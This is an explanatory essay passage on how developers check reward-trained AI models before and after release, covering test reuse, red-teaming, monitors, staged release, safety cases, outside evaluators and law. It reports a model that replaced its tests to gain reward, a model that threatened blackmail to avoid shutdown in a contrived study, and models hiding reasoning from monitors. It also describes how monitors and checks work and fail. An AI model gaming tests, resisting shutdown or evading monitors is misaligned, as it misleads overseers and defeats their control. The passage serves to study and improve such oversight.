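Shang and colleagues also identify errors that make little difference. An answer that scores below the current average usually becomes less likely, so its exact score hardly matters. An error on a very improbable answer can also be harmless, because training barely affects that answer.

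The guarantee for improbable answers holds only for a limited training time, and the probability it requires shrinks exponentially as that time grows. A rare exploit that is harmless in a short run can therefore dominate a longer one. This could explain how the model learned to replace its tests, even though it did so in only 0.09 per cent of answers before training. The test-replacing answers also earned full marks on problems where nearly everything else failed.

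Whether an error in a reward model matters depends on the policy and the length of training as well as the reward. Developers usually judge a reward model by how often it ranks pairs or groups of answers correctly, which doesn't take the policy or the length of training into account. Shang and colleagues trained four language models with 13 reward models each and compared this accuracy with the improvement in true reward. They then adjusted the measure so that it didn't penalise errors that are harmless according to their theory. The adjusted measure usually predicted the improvement better, but the correlation stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

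## Reviewing a candidate before and after release

Whether an error in a reward does harm depends on what the search finds, so a developer can't tell from the reward alone and has to examine the candidate. This review starts before training, when the developer decides which properties a candidate must keep, and continues after release.

### Listing the properties that must survive

Hazard analysis is a systematic way to find requirements that a reward leaves out. An engineer starts from a harm, such as a crash or a stranded passenger, and works back to the commands that could cause it. In systems-theoretic process analysis, which Nancy Leveson developed at MIT, the engineer takes each command and considers four ways it could be unsafe. The table shows this analysis for the automated cars that were supposed to merge from a ramp.

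| How a command can be unsafe | Example on the ramp | Effect on average speed |
|---|---|---|
| Missing when needed | The car does not brake for a vehicle alongside | Large fall if they collide and block the road |
| Given when it does harm | The car brakes hard with a vehicle close behind | Small fall unless they collide |
| Too early or too late | The car merges before a gap opens | Small fall as other drivers slow down |
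| Stopped too soon or continued too long | The car waits on the ramp for an hour | Rise, because the highway flows freely |

The last row describes what the larger networks learned to do. An engineer who had listed that behavior before training could have set a limit, such as a maximum wait of two minutes for any car, and tested every candidate against it. The row is easier to write in hindsight. The method gives the engineer a reason to consider long waits, but someone still has to think of the case where a car never merges.

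*Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues, 2022) proposes a document, the Reward Report, in which designers describe the system, what it optimises, whom it affects, how it works, how they evaluated it and how they will maintain it. The more common model card describes a trained model but does not record why the designers chose a learning method, what they expected from it, or what evidence would prove them wrong.

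In *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022) say that designers also state in advance what would make them revise the document. Designers keep a log of changes because some harms appear only after release. In *Designing societally beneficial reinforcement learning systems*, Lambert, Snoswell and colleagues (2022) give the example of a news recommender that earns reward for clicks. Editors may respond by writing more sensational headlines, but the designer had treated headlines as a fixed part of the environment. Designers can't reliably predict such effects, so a document written before training will miss some of them.

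Gilbert and colleagues wrote sample reports for Meta's chatbot BlenderBot 3, a game-playing program, a film recommender and a traffic controller. The samples illustrate the format but are not evidence that teams who use it release fewer harmful systems.

### Testing on evidence the selection never used

After training, the developer tests the candidate for the listed properties, using data and measurements not used in training or selection. Even a good test can leave a serious risk if many bad candidates reach it.

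Suppose a check misses one in ten of the candidates that violate a property and never rejects a sound one. If 50 candidates in 1,000 violate the property, the check passes on average 5 of them and all 950 sound ones, so about 0.5 per cent of the accepted candidates violate it. If stronger optimisation raises the number of violating candidates to 600 in 1,000, the check passes on average 60 of them and all 400 sound ones, so about 13 per cent of the accepted candidates violate it.

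| Candidates that violate the property | Accepted candidates that violate it: check misses 1 in 10 | Check misses 1 in 2 | Two independent checks, each misses 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.5% | 2.6% | 0.05% |
| 20% | 2.4% | 11% | 0.2% |
| 60% | 13% | 43% | 1.5% |

A developer who knows only that a check catches 90 per cent of violations can't tell how safe an accepted candidate is. The rejection rate helps because it rises as violations become more common, from 4.5 to 54 per cent in this example. When it rises, a larger share of the accepted candidates is bad too, though a team might take the extra rejections as proof that the check is working.

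The last column requires the two checks to make unrelated mistakes. Two language models trained on similar data may miss the same fault, and a second check that misses exactly what the first one misses catches no additional faults.

The miss rate may not hold under new conditions. Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a non-profit that studies loss of control over AI, said in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that it is very difficult to make test results informative outside the settings tested.

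### How a test wears out

Held-out data, which developers keep out of training, gradually become less useful for testing when developers use the results to guide the next candidate. This can happen even if they see only total scores.

A developer who knows nothing about a subject can still beat chance on a test of 1,000 yes-or-no questions. The developer submits many sets of random answers, sees only the score for each, and reverses every answer in any set that scores below 50 per cent. The developer then answers each question by a majority vote of these sets. Each set agrees with the answer key slightly more than half the time, and the vote combines these small advantages into a higher score.

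| Submissions | Best random set on the test | Majority vote on the test | Majority vote on new questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 52% | 53% | 50% |
| 100 | 54% | 60% | 50% |
| 1,000 | 55% | 79% | 50% |

In 2015, Avrim Blum and Moritz Hardt described an attack of this kind on competition leaderboards. A developer can do the same thing unintentionally by repeatedly keeping the changes that raise a held-out score, which copies information from the answer key into the candidate.

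A safety check similarly becomes less effective with repeated use. For example, a developer might have 100 candidates, of which 40 are sound, 54 have a violation the check detects, and 6 have one it can't detect. The developer rejects the 54 and builds the next round from the other 46. If candidates pass their properties on to their successors and the undetected violation earns extra reward, each of the 6 might have twice as many successors as each sound candidate.

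| Round | Candidates the check rejects | Accepted candidates that violate the property |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 54% | 13% |
| 2 | 0% | 23% |
| 3 | 0% | 38% |
| 4 | 0% | 55% |

From the second round, every candidate passes because the check's results have become part of the proxy, and selection has removed the violations the check can detect. The check works as it did before, but the pass rate can look like success even if other violations remain.

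Real benchmarks have sometimes held up better than this under repeated use. In 2019, Benjamin Recht and colleagues built new test sets for two heavily used image-recognition benchmarks, CIFAR-10 and ImageNet. Models scored 3 to 15 percentage points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images, but their ranking barely changed. The researchers attributed the drop mainly to slightly harder images rather than to years of reuse. This is reassuring about ordinary research, but an automatic search that can query a scorer thousands of times is much more like the voting attack.

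The most direct remedy is a fresh test, although writing one takes time and its results aren't strictly comparable with the old ones. Another is to limit what each query reveals. Blum and Hardt suggested publishing a new score only when it beats the previous best by a clear margin, which would give the random guesser almost no information. Cynthia Dwork and colleagues proposed a filter in the same year. If a candidate does about equally well on training and held-out data, the developer learns only that the results agree. Otherwise, the developer receives the held-out result with random noise added. The held-out data stay reliable for many more queries, but not indefinitely, because each reported disagreement uses up part of a fixed allowance.

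Developers can also keep one check out of training. For example, monitors read a model's written reasoning for signs of misbehaviour. According to Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*, OpenAI advises against showing this reasoning to automated graders, so that training doesn't teach the model to hide its intentions from the monitors.

Such a rule is easy to break by accident. A community post, *OpenAI Just Admitted a Safety Process Went Wrong During Training*, relays OpenAI's disclosure in May 2026 that some training runs had included the model's reasoning in the reward, against company policy. The affected models included GPT-5.4 Thinking. OpenAI found no clear sign that the models' reasoning had become less useful for monitoring, fixed the training process and asked three outside groups to review its analysis.

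### Searching for failures

A fixed test shows how a candidate behaves in the situations the test's designers chose. In a failure search, or red-teaming, people or programs change the situation until something goes wrong. This finds rare failures that a fixed test would miss, as stress testing did for the aircraft collision avoidance system ACAS X. OpenAI reports that it now has teams of its strongest models try to escape its training environment and reach the internet.

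A failure found this way proves that something can happen, but gives little evidence of how often it will. Transformer's *Are AI scheming evaluations broken?* describes a well-known example from 2025, in which Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 threatened to reveal a fictional user's affair to avoid being shut down. The researchers had set out to produce blackmail and had closed off the model's other options one by one. A report that year from the UK AI Security Institute criticised many studies of this kind for relying on anecdotes and lacking control conditions. A control might be the same scenario without the shutdown threat, to test whether the threat affects the behaviour.

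Searches also don't show how many failures they missed, but two teams working independently can make a rough estimate. If one team finds 20 distinct failures, the other finds 15, and 10 are on both lists, the second team has found half of the first team's failures. It has then probably found about half of all the failures, so the total is about 30. The teams found 25 between them, which leaves about 5 unfound. The true number is likely to be higher, because both teams tend to find the obvious failures.

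### The authority to block a release

Test results protect users only if someone can act on them. *OpenAI Ignored Employees Who Warned It Wasn’t Doing Enough About Security* (Frenkel, Volz and Freedman, 2026) reports that two OpenAI employees emailed executives months before the Hugging Face attack, worried that the company was not properly monitoring its newest models during tests. Executives replied that the tests had to proceed as quickly as possible to keep the release on schedule. The account is based on emails the newspaper saw and on unnamed employees, and it does not establish that more monitoring would have prevented the attack.

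OpenAI's guidelines of September 2026 give reviewers more power. 卜 describes the procedure in a Chinese news report, *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*. The team that plans a training run writes the argument that it is safe. Another staff member then writes a dissent that looks for gaps in the argument and independently assesses the risk, and the team has to answer it. The case next goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, any one of whom can stop the run.

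Giving several reviewers a veto helps if they notice different things. If three reviewers each have an independent 50 per cent chance of spotting a fatal flaw, at least one will spot it 87.5 per cent of the time. Reviewers who read the same document and work for the same company are less independent. In *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, thezvi would also give vetoes to the board and to technical staff, so that the power does not rest with one level of management.

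Reviewers also have to feel free to object. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, who warned that the dismissals could discourage others from speaking openly. Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’* quotes the company's reply that they had broken rules on sensitive information and that it had not dismissed them for raising concerns. Outsiders can't verify either account, but the dismissals could discourage objections even if OpenAI's account is correct, because other employees may not believe it.

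OpenAI's decision to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra is evidence that a review can stop a release, but we can't tell from one case how many unsafe candidates reviews let through.

### Releasing in stages

A limited release exposes a candidate to real use while few people can be harmed. OpenAI divides the process into research, use by its own employees, and wider release, and requires a safety review before a candidate moves to the next stage.

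The best evidence for releasing models in stages comes from a model OpenAI trained for long tasks. *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (OpenAI, 2026) reports that limited internal use revealed failures that earlier tests had not covered. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests, added monitoring of whole sequences of actions, and then restored limited access. It found that improving the model on these tests led to safer behaviour in real use. That is the company's own finding, and the tests are now weaker evidence about the model because developers have used them to improve it.

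A small stage of a staged release can miss rare harms. A trial of 1,000 conversations will probably miss a harmful answer that occurs once in 10,000. A larger trial helps only if someone recognises the answer as harmful. Staging also does little to catch harms that take longer to appear than the trial lasts.

David Robinson, who oversaw safety reports for 12 of OpenAI's model launches before resigning, argues that "the time for trial and error is over". He wants safeguards closer to those of aviation and nuclear power, according to CNA's *OpenAI safety employee quits, says 'time for trial and error is over'*. OpenAI says it pauses training or holds models back when it needs to slow down. Robinson's objection to trial and error is strongest where one failure would be irreversible. For a fault such as excessive flattery, a small trial followed by a correction is a reasonable way to learn.

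Harm can occur before release. The Hugging Face attack began during an evaluation, so the first stage needs its own safeguards. OpenAI now considers it responsible to train frontier models without live internet access.

### A guard and a way back

Some systems are checked while they run. In the Simplex design, which the computer scientist Lui Sha described in 2001, a complicated controller normally runs the system and a simple, verified one serves as a backup. A monitor switches to the backup while the backup can still keep the system safe. Engineers have to verify only the backup and the switching rule, so the complicated controller can be a neural network that nobody fully understands.

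Take a cart that a learned policy drives towards a wall. The cart can accelerate at 1 metre per second squared and brake at 2, and the monitor decides ten times a second. Before each step, the monitor assumes the worst, that the policy will accelerate as hard as it can:

distance needed = distance covered in the step + (speed after the step)² / (2 × braking rate)

At 2 metres per second, the cart could cover 0.205 metres in the step and reach 2.1 metres per second. It would then need 1.10 metres to stop. The monitor therefore switches to the brake when the wall is less than about 1.31 metres away. This rule is a constraint rather than a penalty, because it applies however much reward the policy would gain from another step.

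The guarantee depends on values such as the braking rate. If worn brakes slow the cart at only 1.5 metres per second squared, it needs 1.33 metres to stop from 2 metres per second, and the handover comes too late. The guard also protects only the property its designers defined, so it would not stop the policy from overheating the motor.

Shielding applies the idea to reinforcement learning. In a version that Mohammed Alshiekh and colleagues described in 2018, an algorithm uses a simplified model of the environment and a formal safety rule to work out which actions could make a violation unavoidable. The shield blocks those actions during both training and use, so the policy can explore without causing damage. But if the shield corrects unsafe actions and the policy still earns the full reward, training does not discourage the policy from choosing them, and removing the shield afterward would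 be dangerous.

Language-model agents have no simple, verified substitute that can finish their work, so the usual fallback is to stop them. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) describes OpenAI's monitoring system, in which classifiers inspect the model's internal activity at every token (roughly every word) and pass suspicious cases to automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of a concern. If a critical boundary has likely been breached, staff should then pause the activity unless they can show within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. The system adds about 20 per cent to the computing cost of the activity it monitors.

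The cart's guard acts within a tenth of a second because a formula defines the danger, but someone has to judge whether an agent's network request is legitimate. If that takes an hour, the agent can do a lot in the meantime. Monitoring can therefore limit an incident without preventing it.

A developer also needs to be able to return to the previous version, which means keeping it ready to run and practising the switch. Going back stops further harm but can't recall a message the agent has sent or restore a file it has deleted.

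### Safety cases before training continues

The evidence from all these steps needs to support a decision. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define a safety case as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. The argument divides a broad claim into narrower ones until tests or calculations can support each one. A reviewer can then challenge a particular step instead of arguing over the results as a whole.

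On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. This would move the review from the finished model to the training process. OpenAI reported that it had already put its largest planned run on hold in August while it gathered more evidence of alignment.

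The proposed case covers how training avoids rewarding bad behaviour, how the environment contains the model and how monitors detect problems. Developers would repair tasks that reward exploits, keep tamper-proof records of agents' actions, and set limits on a model's ability to recognise tests. A training run would pause automatically if staff did not respond to a priority alert in time.

OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and accepts that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or nuclear plants. The guidelines cover only reinforcement learning, not later deployment. thezvi worries that they rely on lists of risks, which can omit risks nobody has thought of. He would also count an attempt at misbehaviour as an incident even if a safeguard stopped it, which would give reviewers evidence about the model itself, separate from the strength of its safeguards.

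### Evaluators inside the laboratories

A company that writes its own safety case benefits from concluding that its model is safe. Anthropic and OpenAI have therefore agreed to let outside evaluators examine training records and question staff, as well as test the finished model.

Anthropic's first choice was Faculty, which belongs to the consulting firm Accenture. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group, and that a group of evaluators has argued against such commercial ties. Anthropic later gave the non-profit METR employee-level access. Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* quotes practitioners who welcomed this. It also quotes another practitioner, Jacob Krell, who objected that "six people cannot audit a frontier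 AI lab" and expected them to spend most of their time keeping up with the documents.

OpenAI signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The terms below come from thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Evaluator | What it examines | Limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against their developers, and whether safeguards would detect it | Six people for four months |
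| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | One run at first |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, and no publication of results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models, to monitor and debug training | Written mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce's work may be the most useful for judging how much to trust a pass, because that depends on how many violations the tests miss. Apollo's claims depend on one another. One is that models have not attempted subversion during internal use, and another is that OpenAI could detect the reasoning behind any attempt. If OpenAI could not detect that reasoning, a clean record is weak evidence that models made no attempts.

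thezvi welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of the employee-level access OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised. The engagements are short, evaluators can't read the company's internal messages, and none of them checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules.

Publication is also in dispute. Two people told Reuters that as late as 5 October both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators could publish (*Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*). Anthropic replied that evaluators it already knew controlled their own conclusions and publications, though it reserved the right to approve reports by new ones. OpenAI said that it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports. Under its later agreement with Apollo, OpenAI can ask for confidential information to be removed, but not merely because a finding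 is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the removals affect its conclusions.

### Learned components in aircraft

Aviation regulators can refuse a release, but they wrote most of their software guidance before learned components were common. Under the usual standard, DO-178C, engineers trace each requirement to the code that meets it and test that code. They can't do this with a neural network, because no single weight corresponds to a requirement.

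The European Union Aviation Safety Agency published guidance in 2024 under which engineers define the conditions in which a learned component will operate, show that the training and test data cover them, and verify the trained model. The guidance applies to models that stop learning before approval and to systems that assist people or work alongside them. It covers supervised and unsupervised learning and leaves reinforcement learning for later. The US Federal Aviation Administration's 2024 roadmap also distinguishes between systems that have finished learning and those that continue to learn in service.

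A policy that keeps changing is harder to approve because each change produces a new candidate, and a test result applies only to the version the engineers tested.

### What the law requires

Aircraft need certification whatever software they carry. The 2024 guidance on machine learning is not law, but an applicant who does not follow it must satisfy the regulator another way. Fewer review steps are compulsory for general AI models.

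| Practice | Status in 2026 |
|---|---|
| Aircraft certification | Binding |
| California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act | Binding: large developers must publish a safety framework and follow it |
| EU AI Act duties for the most capable general models | Binding: developers must assess and reduce systemic risks |
| EU Code of Practice for general models | Voluntary, but one way to show compliance |
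| OpenAI's guidelines on safety cases | Voluntary company policy |
| White House accord on outside auditors | Voluntary |
| Evaluators inside laboratories | Voluntary, though a signed contract binds both sides |

In May 2026, OpenAI published a Frontier Governance Framework to explain how its practices fit the Californian and European rules. The framework covers models that OpenAI has released and, in some cases, internal use that could let a model evade oversight (OpenAI, 2026). The company's other internal practices go further than these laws require, so it could legally drop them.

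OpenAI's *The AI policy window is open. We need to act* (Lehane, 2026) called on Congress to adopt mandatory national safety requirements based on a model's capabilities, and promised support for state laws in the meantime. The company then proposed common limits at which every developer would have to show that its safeguards work before building more capable models. It argues that a laboratory that holds back alone can lose ground to its competitors. According to *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026), the first check would test how well people can monitor a model, but the proposal does not specify the threshold or what a developer must do to pass.
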